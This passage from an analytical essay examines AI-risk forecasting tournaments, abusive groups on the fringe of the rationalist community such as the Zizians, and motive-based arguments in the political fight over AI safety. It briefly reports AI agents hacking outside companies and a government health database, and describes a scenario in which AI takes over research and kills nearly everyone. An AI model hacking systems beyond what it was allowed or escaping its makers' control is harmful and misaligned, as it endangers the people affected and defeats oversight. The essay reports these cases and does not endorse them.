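The experts were not a random sample of their professions. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One reader of the results noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. This reader suspected that experts who would spend months discussing the end of the world with strangers were unusually open to strange ideas. The tournament therefore does not show what experts in general think. It is also limited by the superforecasters' lack of special knowledge of these subjects.

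The meaning of such small percentages is also in some doubt. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as one in 10,000, instead of a percentage. A reader asked whether the same effect might explain the high figures for AI. An employee of the institute replied that the experts had mostly formed their views beforehand and that superforecasters are used to probabilities, so the wording probably affected them less. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could account for an eightfold gap.

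Participants had practical explanations for why four months of argument hadn't produced agreement. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waiting more than a week for comments, by which time the details had faded. Another had never had a conversation in a comment thread that changed both people's minds, and had wanted to talk to the others directly. A third wondered whether dividing people into experts and superforecasters had made each side more stubborn. Any of these explanations could be true even if nobody reasoned badly. The institute later tried a smaller adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a study together.

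### How the forecasters did

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
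|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The olympiad result alone should shift opinion noticeably. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right about AI should afterwards have put the chance that the experts were the better guide at

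8.6 / (8.6 + 2.3) ≈ 79%.

The four results amount to one surprise, because the same improvement in language models led to all of them. Multiplying the ratios for all four rows, which gives odds of about 65 to 1, therefore overstates the evidence.

The experts' lead disappears on other subjects. Both groups expected too much progress in green technology, and the experts' forecasts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts may have done better on AI partly because they expected most technologies to advance quickly, and AI was the one that did.

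Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant could not beat a forecast of no change or a forecast that current trends would continue. Those forecasts did well because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen.

The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but the most and least accurate quarters of participants held similar views on the risk of extinction, and every correlation was close to zero. With so few questions, luck strongly affects scores, so the analysis could have missed a weak connection. More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

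### What forecasters expected in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May 2026 that repeated a question from nine months before. The panel rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between the two groups from 0.36 to 0.17 points. People who had been wrong about AI could therefore change their minds, although they did so more in response to events than to the other side's arguments.

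The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median date of 2050 if that happened. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. They were no longer more sceptical than the experts about how fast AI would develop, although the panel's members and questions differ from the tournament's.

Their short-term forecasts soon looked too low again. The panel predicted the length of the longest software task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR reported a model that reached 3.1 hours. In November METR estimated that the length of task models complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6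 months. If the 80% figure has grown at the same pace since May, it will reach about 14 hours by the end of the year, four times the median forecast.

A second survey, from May and June, covered harm from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progressed rapidly, meaning that it matched or surpassed the best people at both mental and physical work. In the rapid case, experts also attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI.

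These figures show that the speed of progress affects how worried experts are. Some respondents thought smaller disasters would lead governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The figures don't show whether experts have grown more or less worried since 2022, because the tournament's figures of 3% and 0.38% were for extinction.

Even when a forecasting question is clear, people can disagree about whether a prediction came true. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The institute did not count the order because Anthropic had already released the models. That follows the question's wording, but someone who had predicted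 early government action could reasonably feel vindicated.

### When a predicted date moves

Forecasters who expect powerful AI soon also revise their dates, and critics often treat this as the excuse-making that Festinger described. The best-known recent example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027, and in one of its two endings AI kills nearly everyone a few years later.

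When AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo, its lead author, had a median date of 2028 for AGI, so the title left many readers with a date he thought slightly too early. By November 2025 he was saying "around 2030". In December, he and his colleagues published a new model that put the full automation of programming about three years later than their previous model had. Then progress sped up, and in April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for that step earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Someone protecting a prophecy would be unlikely to publish each revision, or to revise the dates in both directions.

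A date that keeps moving later does not prove bad faith either. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year. Their median date is then between six and seven years away. If a year passes without AGI, the median is still that far away, so the date has moved a year later even though the person's view hasn't changed.

A fairer test is how much probability the person gave to AGI arriving in the years that have already passed. After five years without AGI, someone who gave it 10% a year has seen something they thought 59% likely. Someone who gave it 1% a year has seen something they thought 95% likely. The second person has done better, but only by a factor of 1.6, which is far too small a difference to show who is right. A person who had been 95% sure of AGI within those five years would have done worse than the second person by a factor of 19. Yudkowsky's early dates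 for nanotechnology did badly because he was so confident in them. A vaguer forecaster could have been just as wrong and lost much less.

### From capability to catastrophe

The sceptics in the tournament predicted AI progress badly, and many people who were worried about AI did better. This supports what Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving conceded in 2026 about colleagues who had expected rapid progress. It may also suggest that people who were right about how capable AI would become are probably right about how dangerous it is, but that depends on why the sceptics were calm.

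Imagine three people in 2022 who think that AI can cause extinction only if it progresses rapidly.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Chance of extinction if progress is rapid | Overall risk in 2022 | Risk once rapid progress is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried expert | 50% | 6% | 3% | 6% |
| Sceptic about progress | 10% | 3.8% | 0.38% | 3.8% |
| Sceptic about danger | 50% | 0.76% | 0.38% | 0.76% |

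Both sceptics start with the superforecasters' estimate. When progress turns out to be rapid, the sceptic about progress has to raise that estimate tenfold, which brings it close to the expert's. The sceptic about danger only has to double theirs, which leaves the expert's estimate eight times as high.

Evidence from the tournament suggests that many of its sceptics were closer to the second kind. The participants most worried about AI and those least worried gave surprisingly similar answers to 45 shorter-term questions, although they disagreed widely about extinction. According to one reader of the results, they disagreed mostly about whether to judge AI by the details of the technology or by how similar predictions had turned out in the past, rather than about dates. An AI winning a gold medal in mathematics does little to settle that question. An unexpectedly capable AI should therefore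 make both sides more worried without narrowing their disagreement much.

A better test would be an event before the catastrophe that one side thinks is much more likely than the other does. The 2026 panel estimated the chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. But the median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, so such an event would surprise neither group, and each could fit it into its existing beliefs.

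## How some small groups turned abusive or violent

Forecasters sometimes learn from events that they were wrong. But several small groups on the edge of the rationalist community spent much of their time on questions that no event could settle, many of them about members' own minds. A few of these groups did serious harm. Former members of Leverage Research, an independent research organisation, remember panic attacks and factions fighting each other with occult rituals. People from Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival in Nevada, accuse its leader of abuse. Prosecutors have charged alleged members of a third group, the Zizians, over a series of killings.

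Journalists often call such groups cults. A more neutral term is *high-demand group*, meaning a group that claims much of its members' time, loyalty and private life. Some high-demand groups are good for their members, and Benton House, the first rationalist group house, seems to have been one of them.

Much of what outsiders know about daily life in these groups comes from Brennan, who belongs to the community. Brennan interviewed ten people associated with various groups, and also spoke to others who knew the community's early years. The interviewees included Brennan's former partners, former clients and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. Because of this closeness, people who distrust outsiders talked openly, but most of them are anonymous, so their stories are hard for others to check. These ties may also make Brennan too ready to accept friends' explanations of what went wrong.

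### Leverage Research

Leverage tried to build a complete theory of psychology called Connection Theory. Members drew charts of how a person's goals and beliefs fitted together. They also practised "belief reporting", in which people resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Someone who was briefly annoyed with a partner might report not loving them and end the relationship as a result.

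The theory did not explain everything, so researchers explored bodywork, which treats the mind through the body, and other alternative practices. They came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions and other signals that people don't consciously notice. "Demon" was at first a metaphor for such a process, but many researchers gradually came to believe that the occult was real. A colleague's belief in demons could be something to work around even when deciding whose turn it was to buy groceries. Zoe Curzi, a former member, had published a similar account in 2021, describing group sessions of two to six hours in which people tried to identify and remove a demon that a rival faction had supposedly put in their minds.

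Leverage's researchers lived together and mostly dated and made friends within the organisation. Leverage provided their meals and transport and handled their post. It also looked after people who had a crisis during "debugging", the long conversations that were meant to fix their mental problems. This support was kind, but anyone who left could lose a job, a home, a therapist and most of their friends at once, and some who left found themselves helpless.

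Brennan's interviewees did not blame any one person. Leverage consisted of many small research groups, and in the worst of them people took turns harming each other. A trainer who had broken someone down in a six-hour session might be unable to sleep because of panic attacks from her own sessions. The groups kept their work secret from one another, so the healthier ones could not see the problems in the others. Leverage also disliked firing people, so it moved even those who were hurting others to a different group.

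### Black Lotus

Black Lotus took many of its ideas from *Mage: The Ascension*, a role-playing game about people who use magic to reshape reality. These ideas were supposed to help members ignore social convention and take charge of their lives. The camp's leader, Brent Dill, supposedly understood them best, which gave him a lot of control over the other members. He also taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves and each other. If someone outside the group was popular, he would say whom that person was exploiting, and sometimes he made it up.

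When a follower objected to his behaviour, Dill would ask several other followers about it. If three said he was wrong and a fourth agreed with him, he sent the fourth to talk to the objector. Suppose each follower has a 25% chance of taking his side. The chance that at least one of four will do so is

1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68%,

and with ten followers it is 94%. The objector hears only from the follower who agrees with Dill, and may conclude that everyone does.

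Brennan calls Dill an "alleged rapist" and reports accounts of sexual boundary violations and pressure to take drugs, but cites no court ruling on any of this. One interviewee thought the cynical teaching had done more harm than the boundary violations or the drug pressure, because it took so long to learn to trust people again. Other interviewees also had good memories. A man who had spent years in a dead-end job told Brennan that Dill had put him in charge of building the camp. He found he could run a team of a dozen people through sixteen-hour days. Another said the group was at its best when Dill was away.

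### The Zizians

Ziz LaSota moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016 to study the dangers of AI, and gained a following for her radical ideas about AI, veganism and gender. Courthouse News reports that the group has roughly ten known members. Outsiders gave the group the name "Zizians". paNOW's *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) reports that LaSota rejects the name and denies that she and her friends formed a cult. Police and prosecutors describe her as the leader, but it is unclear how much she directed anyone.

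Little is known about the group's daily life, because it has no former members to interview and people who joined tended to drop their old friends. Some lived in converted box trucks on rented land in Vallejo, California. They believed that half of the brain could sleep while the other half stayed awake, and had meditation techniques based on this.

Brennan says they also held an unusual version of decision theory, under which they should always escalate when threatened. This is partly sensible, since someone who never gives in to threats may receive fewer of them. But suppose that giving in to a threat costs $1,000 on average and fighting it costs $50,000. Fighting every time then saves money only if it reduces the number of threats more than fiftyfold. Most landlords and border guards have probably never heard of the policy, so it cannot deter them.

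Six people have died in events that the authorities link to the group.

| Who died | What happened | Who faces a murder charge | Latest reported state of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian, an alleged member, 2022 | The landlord Curtis Lind shot her during an attack on him | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham | Trial postponed several times; Dao's case on hold over competency to stand trial (February 2026) |
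| Richard and Rita Zajko, 31 December 2022 | Someone shot them at home in Pennsylvania | Their daughter, Michelle Zajko | Charged in June 2026; she denies killing them |
| Curtis Lind, 17 January 2025 | Someone stabbed him | Maximilian Snyder | Not guilty plea; awaiting trial (February 2026) |
| David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and Felix Bauckholt, an alleged member, 20 January 2025 | Both died in a shootout at a traffic stop in Vermont | Teresa Youngblut, for Maland's death | Not guilty plea; prosecutors want the death penalty; no trial date (June 2026) |

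Prosecutors say that Dao, Leatham and Borhanian were facing eviction when they attacked Lind. According to Courthouse News, the attack shattered part of his skull and left a sword through his torso. Dao and Leatham are charged with murder over Borhanian's death under California's felony murder rule, which applies when anyone dies during a serious crime, even if nobody intended it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Proceedings paused against ‘Zizian’ murder suspect following competency claims*. Lind survived the attack but was killed before he could testify at their trial.

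The public evidence is stronger in some cases than in others. The prosecutor in the Zajko case told reporters that he had no "smoking gun" (VTDigger, 2026). He was certain that Michelle Zajko had been in the house and had arranged the killings, but he did not know who had helped her and found the motive hard to explain. Zajko has suggested that her father killed her mother and then himself. Prosecutors separately accuse her of lying to buy guns, one of which Youngblut allegedly used in Vermont.

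WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reported that seven alleged members were in jail awaiting trial in early 2026. LaSota was one of them, though she was not being held over any of the deaths. Maryland has charged her, Zajko and Daniel Blank with trespassing and with gun and drug offences. Blank's lawyer argued that a court should not hold him just because of who he was with when police arrested him. LaSota also faces a federal charge of having guns while a fugitive. At her lawyers' request, a judge ordered a psychiatric evaluation of whether she was fit to stand trial. Fenton (2026) reported on 12 November, in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, that she would defend herself in the federal case.

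### Benton House

Benton House was meant to recruit talented young rationalists, and its residents also believed that the fate of humanity might depend on them. Mike Blume, a resident who had been depressed, found that his mood and his ability to do things improved a lot there. Someone from one of the healthier groups recalled learning to drive, getting a first programming job and playing games that tested how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. Another remembered writing LessWrong posts, helping someone immigrate and once scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok.

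People in the troubled groups gave Brennan very different answers about their days. One described tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip was a sign that you would let your comrades down in the future. Another compared life in the group to spending years texting a friend through a terrible breakup.

Benton House's residents had the same grand beliefs as people in the troubled groups, and some had similar personal problems, so neither is enough to explain what went wrong elsewhere. But Brennan compared the groups already knowing which had turned out badly, and people who remember the house as happy may have forgotten its worst quarrels.

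### How a group loses its checks

Brennan's explanation begins with distrust of ordinary authorities. Rationalists have some reason for this distrust, since many of them worried about COVID-19 while others were still telling people not to bother with masks. But someone who decides the experts are wrong still has to find better answers. People who can't find them on their own may look for a person who seems to know more than the experts, and by then they have given up the usual ways of checking whether that person is right.

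Members then act on what they have learned. Rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously", which means noticing everything a belief implies and acting on it, and "agency", which means pursuing goals even if that involves unusual behaviour or breaking rules. An error at any step in the argument for a strange decision theory has greater consequences for someone who lives by the theory than for a philosopher who only defends it.

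Friends would normally notice when someone's conclusions had become dangerous, but members of these groups had lost touch with most of their friends. The wider community sometimes added to this isolation. Leverage had a bad reputation among rationalists, so its members had to defend it at parties and went to fewer of them.

The long conversations about psychology also removed a check on members' beliefs, because nobody can disprove that a housemate secretly resents the group the way a programmer can test code by running it. Five hours of discussion can make even the smallest conflict feel important and impossible to resolve. Some people continued these conversations because they believed their depression or lack of discipline was stopping them from helping to prevent human extinction.

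Leverage provides the best evidence for this part of the explanation. Its groups shared an employer and a culture, but those with practical goals, such as the one that developed a cryptocurrency called Reserve, tended to be healthier than those whose members spent ten hours at a time debugging each other. However, steadier people may have preferred the practical projects. The Center for Applied Rationality also worked on psychology but did not become as troubled as Leverage. It mostly tried new techniques on outside volunteers, for about an hour each, and dropped the techniques that did not seem to help.

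### Beliefs or coercion?

According to Brennan, many academics who study abusive groups treat beliefs as secondary. In their view, leaders control people through threats, lack of sleep, isolation and manipulation, and the doctrine merely justifies it. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's 1961 study of "thought reform" in Communist China is an early and influential account of this kind, though Lifton also gave doctrine an important role. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that the beliefs themselves, more than coercion, had done the damage in their groups. They said isolation had made things worse.

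Other research gives some reason to doubt that pressure alone explains why people join. In the 1980s the sociologist Eileen Barker studied people who attended workshops run by the Unification Church, which critics accused of brainwashing recruits. About nine in ten did not join, and most of those who did left within a few years. But these figures are weak evidence about how pressure affects people who already depend on a group for housing and work.

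Brennan's strongest example is Snyder, who seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. If he did kill Lind, it is hard to see how LaSota could have coerced him. But prosecutors allege a more ordinary motive, which Hopkins reported from the courtroom: he wanted to stop Lind from testifying. Someone might do that out of loyalty to the defendants, whether or not they believed in an unusual decision theory.

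Brennan is "unequivocal" that the group attacked Lind and fought the border agents because of its decision theory, but also admits that anything an outsider writes about the group's inner life is speculative. The admission seems more reasonable than the claim, since no court has decided who did what or why. Even if the defendants had argued for escalation for years, they may have acted out of fear or anger.

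For the other two groups, the interviews are better evidence because the interviewees had been there, but they don't show that beliefs mattered more than pressure. Black Lotus was apparently fine when Dill was absent, although its members still had the same ideas, which suggests his behaviour was the main cause. At Leverage, where nobody seems to have been in full control, the belief in hidden mental influences gave people a reason to keep interrogating each other. People who leave such a group may also prefer to think that an argument persuaded them, rather than that someone controlled them.

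### When the stakes seem to excuse anything

Several interviewees thought that consequentialism, which judges actions only by their results, was especially risky to take seriously. Dill convinced some followers that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed. They then thought it right to devote any amount of time, money and emotional energy to his recovery. If he had even a one-in-a-million chance of preventing human extinction, helping him would save 8,000 lives in expectation, and a few friends' exhaustion would look trivial. This is close to Pascal's mugging, since the person who benefits from the sacrifice also makes the claim that its payoff could be enormous.

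Enormous stakes can also distort people's sense of proportion. An interviewee who knew about the Zizians said that their story made every action seem full of meaning. Small things then felt as important as big ones, so a gunfight with the police might seem no more exceptional than a quarrel about the washing-up.

In September 2022, two months before FTX collapsed, Holden Karnofsky warned effective altruists about a more general version of this problem. In the essay *EA Is About Maximization, and Maximization Is Perilous*, he argued that people who try to get as much as possible of one thing will tend to sacrifice everything else. He considered this a terrible idea unless they are sure they have chosen the right thing, and effective altruists disagree about what is good and cannot reliably measure it. He thought the movement had mostly avoided disaster because its members were moderate people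 with a mixture of ordinary values who did not take its central idea to its limit.

Even someone who cares only about results has reason to distrust an argument for a terrible act. Suppose 1,000 people each consider committing a serious crime for the sake of humanity, and the crime would help in only one case. If the person in that case judges correctly and 2% of the others wrongly reach the same conclusion, about 21 people will believe their crime is justified, and 20 of them will be wrong. Anyone who reaches that conclusion should therefore give it only about a 5% chance of being right, however convincing it feels. Higher stakes make more crimes look worthwhile, so more people make this mistake.

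### How unusual are these groups?

Very few people belonged to any of these groups. There are about ten known Zizians, while 2,078 people answered the 2024 survey of effective altruists and more than 3,000 answered a 2016 survey of LessWrong readers. Many more people read the same essays without answering either survey. Brennan counts "perhaps half a dozen" small groups with very strange beliefs, and thinks some of them did no harm beyond spreading bad ideas.

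Nobody knows whether that is a lot. A fair comparison would need the community's size and a count of all its abusive groups, along with the same figures for churches, start-ups or meditation centres. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more troubled than other people, but are more interesting to read about. Suppose two communities each have 10,000 members and ten abusive groups, and reporters write about six of the groups in the community whose members discuss demons and decision theory, but only one in the other. The first community will look six times as dangerous to readers.

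The number of deaths does not settle the question either. Prosecutors attribute four of the six deaths to alleged Zizians. The other two were Borhanian, whom Lind shot, and Bauckholt, whom a border agent shot. The United States has about five homicides a year for every 100,000 people, so 10,000 average Americans would commit about five in a decade. Rationalists are younger and better educated than average, so it is hard to say how many to expect from them. Ten average Americans would be expected to commit about 0.001 homicides in two years, which is roughly the period in which the four killings took place. If the allegations are true, the Zizians killed people at thousands of times the average rate, but that rate does not show how dangerous the community around them is, because reporters singled out this group after people had died.

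## What a charge of bias shows about the belief

Even if every allegation against the Zizians is true, that does not change how dangerous AI is. This is easy to see with a group of ten, but people often forget it when the charge is milder and covers a whole movement. Evidence that people believe in the danger because their friends do is not evidence that AI will not cause a catastrophe, which has to come from studying the technology.

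### When the origin of a belief matters

Someone who rejects a belief only because of where it came from commits the *genetic fallacy*. The philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel coined the term, according to *why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog. One example is objecting to smoking bans because Nazi Germany had one. The objection fails because there is overwhelming evidence that smoking is harmful, and people would have found that evidence even if the Nazi party had never existed.

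A belief's origin can still affect whether we should trust it. *The Genetic Fallacy*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. We trust its moves because we know how the program searches for them, although we cannot follow the search ourselves. If we learned that it had picked a move at random, we would have to judge that move by looking at the board. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a *debunking argument*, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term defines as one that uses a belief's origin "to undermine its justification". Such an argument leaves open whether the belief is true.

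Bayes' rule, the formula for changing a probability in response to evidence, shows what a sound debunking argument can achieve. Suppose an institute has studied a new technology and announced that it is dangerous. Before you heard this, you put the chance of danger at 10%, or odds of one to nine. To get your new odds, multiply the old ones by

(chance of this verdict if the technology is dangerous) ÷ (chance of this verdict if it is safe).

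If the institute would raise the alarm about 80% of dangerous technologies and 20% of safe ones, your new odds are

1/9 × 80/20 = 4/9,

which is a probability of 31%. You then discover that the institute hires only people who are already worried and drives out anyone who changes their mind. It would have announced danger 95% of the time whatever the truth was. The odds are now

1/9 × 95/95 = 1/9,

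and you are back at 10%.

The discovery cut your estimate from 31% to 10% only by removing evidence that you should not have counted. The drop may feel like evidence that the technology is safe, but someone who has never heard of the institute is also at 10% and has no reason to go lower. The institute's verdict could justify an estimate below 10% only if the institute were *more* likely to raise the alarm about safe technologies than about dangerous ones, and few people accuse even their worst opponents of that.

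The estimate you return to should include everything else you know. If you have also checked an experiment that doubles the odds of danger, you return to odds of two to nine, or a probability of about 18%. An argument also still counts after a charge of bias, because you can check it yourself. Thorstad could dispute two of Carlsmith's six steps without deciding whether Carlsmith was biased.

Few groups ignore evidence completely. Suppose the institute would raise the alarm about 95% of dangerous technologies and 60% of safe ones. Its warning should then raise your estimate that a technology is dangerous from 10% to 15%. If it announced that the technology was safe, your estimate should fall to 1.4%, compared with 2.7% if the more balanced institute had said the same. A critic who wants to dismiss the agreement among people who worry about AI therefore has to show that they would have agreed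 whatever the evidence was, and a motive alone does not show this. Daniel Kokotajlo, for instance, moved his forecast later when AI progress slowed and earlier when it sped up, although he was forecasting dates, not danger.

### Motives on both sides

The same test applies to people who dismiss the risk. AI companies want customers, investors want their shares to rise, and governments want growth and military power. Forlini reports that the Trump administration opposes AI regulation partly because it fears that a slowdown would bring down the American stock market, which AI shares have pushed up. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, writes that Trump sees the AI boom as his own and the warnings as an attempt to deny him his place in history. A politician with those interests would probably call AI safe whether or not it was, so such reassurance is weak evidence that it is.

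Chappell similarly argues that wealthy academics have social and financial reasons to prefer a morality that values "saying the right things over opening their wallets", so effective altruism would provoke a backlash even if its principles were entirely correct. If so, the backlash is poor evidence against the movement, but it is no evidence for it either, because mistaken movements also provoke backlashes.

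One side may be more biased than the other, even if we apply the same test to both. People can make far more money from AI than from warning about it, but those who warn about it have more often chosen their careers because of what they already believed. Nobody has measured which of these distorts judgement more. Ignoring everyone with a stake in the question would leave you hardly anyone to listen to, and your own initial estimate may be biased too.

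People's statements are more informative when they go against their interests. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk joined Dario Amodei in calling for slower AI development after AI agents hacked outside companies. According to Basu, Trump asked why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their own companies.

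Suppose the chief executive of an AI company would call for a slowdown 10% of the time if AI were very dangerous, but only 2% of the time if it were not, because a slowdown is expensive. Someone who had put the chance that AI is very dangerous at 10% should raise it to 36% on hearing such a call. But if the rules for a slowdown would hurt smaller rivals more than the executive's own company, the executive might call for them 8% of the time even when there was little danger, and the estimate should rise only to 12%. Trump's adviser David Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suspected a motive of this second kind, suggesting that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the coming elections and the growing threat from open-source AI. To find out which calculation applies, one would have to look at particular rules and work out who would gain from them.

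### What the two sides disagree about

If the dispute over AI were mainly about motives and values, the two sides should disagree about little else. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used three language models to analyse 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. The models broke each guest's case into steps, then compared optimists with pessimists to find the first step on which they disagreed.

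On human extinction, the models compared 43 pessimistic conclusions with 26 optimistic ones and found a disagreement in 1,072 pairs. The disagreement began with a claim about causes in 37% of these pairs, a forecast in 27%, a present fact in 19%, a definition in 17% and a moral value in only about 1%. Many of the disputes about causes were about whether engineers can design how an AI behaves, or whether its behaviour will emerge in ways nobody can foresee. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, said that people can control AI through its design, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said that controlling a superintelligent AI is impossible.

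About ten guests explained why their opponents held their beliefs, as well as or instead of answering them. Six on the worried side blamed complacency or denial, including among researchers who find the risks too unsettling to face. On the other side, two traced the fear of AI to culture, including a century of stories about robots taking over. One attributed it to the status anxiety of prominent men who are used to being the cleverest person around, and one compared it to a new religion. Each may have been right about somebody, but these explanations don't help decide whether LeCun or Yampolskiy is right.

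Truong and colleagues expected warnings about AI to rely heavily on moral appeals, but pessimistic conclusions relied on moral claims slightly less than neutral ones did. Industry executives were less likely than academics to be pessimistic, as one would expect if their interests influenced them. But that difference could easily be due to chance, and even if it isn't, people who think AI is safe may be more willing to run an AI company.

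The podcast's guests are not typical of people who argue about AI, and they may be more polite in a long, friendly interview than they are online. The 1,072 pairs come from only 69 conclusions, so each conclusion appears in many pairs. All three models agreed on where a disagreement began in about 69% of pairs. Truong and colleagues make no claim about why the guests think as they do. Someone who wants AI to be safe may find it easier to believe that engineers can control it, so motives could underlie the disagreements about causes. Even then, other people can examine the claim about engineering without knowing the motive.

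### The campaign against effective altruism

In September 2026, the Trump administration answered calls for a slowdown largely by attacking the people it held responsible for them. On 14 September, Trump described the warnings as part of a "sick conspiracy" against America and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Scribner reports that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, blamed the push for AI safety on a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, describes how the administration cast effective altruists as the enemy.

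The following week, a memo by one of Trump's political advisers circulated in the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". Curi and Caputo, who obtained the memo, report that it named Amodei as one of the people who built the movement's network. It also mentioned abortion, veganism and Sam Bankman-Fried, but did not directly tie Amodei to abortion or veganism.

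The administration also made a policy argument, that regulation would let China overtake the United States. This deserves an answer, because if American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, the world may get equally dangerous AI from a different country. But someone can accept all of that and still think AI might kill everyone, so the argument doesn't show that the danger is a hoax. The remark about shrimp is even less relevant. A reader who finds concern for shrimp ridiculous might reasonably trust effective altruists' judgement less, and so give less weight to their agreement about AI, but would still have learned nothing about whether engineers can control AI.

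The memo is right that effective altruists helped fund and shape AI safety research. That explains how the idea spread, but it isn't evidence that the idea is false, since the money would have spread a true idea just as easily.

Forlini writes that opponents of regulation attack effective altruism to discredit wider anxiety about AI before that anxiety leads to new laws. This may well be right, but it is another explanation based on motives and does not show that the proposed laws are good.

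Critics on the left explained the movement differently. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced it because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, considers its excesses far worse than the "doomerism" that Trump complained about. The movement serves technology billionaires in the left's account but sabotages their industry in the other. Both accounts could be true of different people, but it is evidently easy to find a discreditable motive for almost any belief.

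Anthropic's leaders have mostly responded by distancing themselves from effective altruism. Dario Amodei has denied being an effective altruist, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, said in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." These replies address whether they belong to the movement, but a good argument for slowing down is equally good whether or not a member makes it.

Peter Singer defended the movement in a reply that Jamil (2026) published on Singer's newsletter under the title *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*. He wrote that effective altruists had warned a decade earlier that AI would not necessarily do what people wanted, and cited recent hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, including one that reached an Australian government health database. These incidents are evidence that AI systems can escape their makers' control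 in small ways, though people who expect such problems to stay manageable may not have been surprised either. Singer also answered the charge about motives with one of his own. He brought up Trump's low approval ratings and cuts to foreign aid, and wrote that the attackers had revealed more about themselves than about their targets.

### Concern outside the movement

The culture of effective altruism cannot be the whole reason that people worry about AI now, because many people outside the movement worry too. The *Politico* poll found that most Americans see at least a moderate risk, and Singer cites another poll in which more than two-thirds were concerned about how fast AI is developing. Curi and Caputo describe AI safety as a bipartisan issue, and Forlini reports that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration's campaign began. The movement's culture may still explain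 why effective altruists worried early, or why some of them are so certain.

This does not make the public a second, independent source of evidence. Many effective altruists work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so those companies' leaders have probably heard the case for worrying from their own staff. Voters may have heard it from those leaders or from films, and someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may be thinking of jobs. As in an information cascade, a million people who repeat one warning add little evidence for it. A security engineer who became worried after investigating one of the hacks would add more, since they might have stayed calm if the logs had shown something harmless.

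## Proposed safeguards and the evidence for them

Members and critics of these movements have proposed many ways to stop a group from fooling itself. Researchers have tested only some of them, mostly on students and forecasters, and seldom on people whose jobs or friendships depended on the answer.

### Scored forecasts and bets

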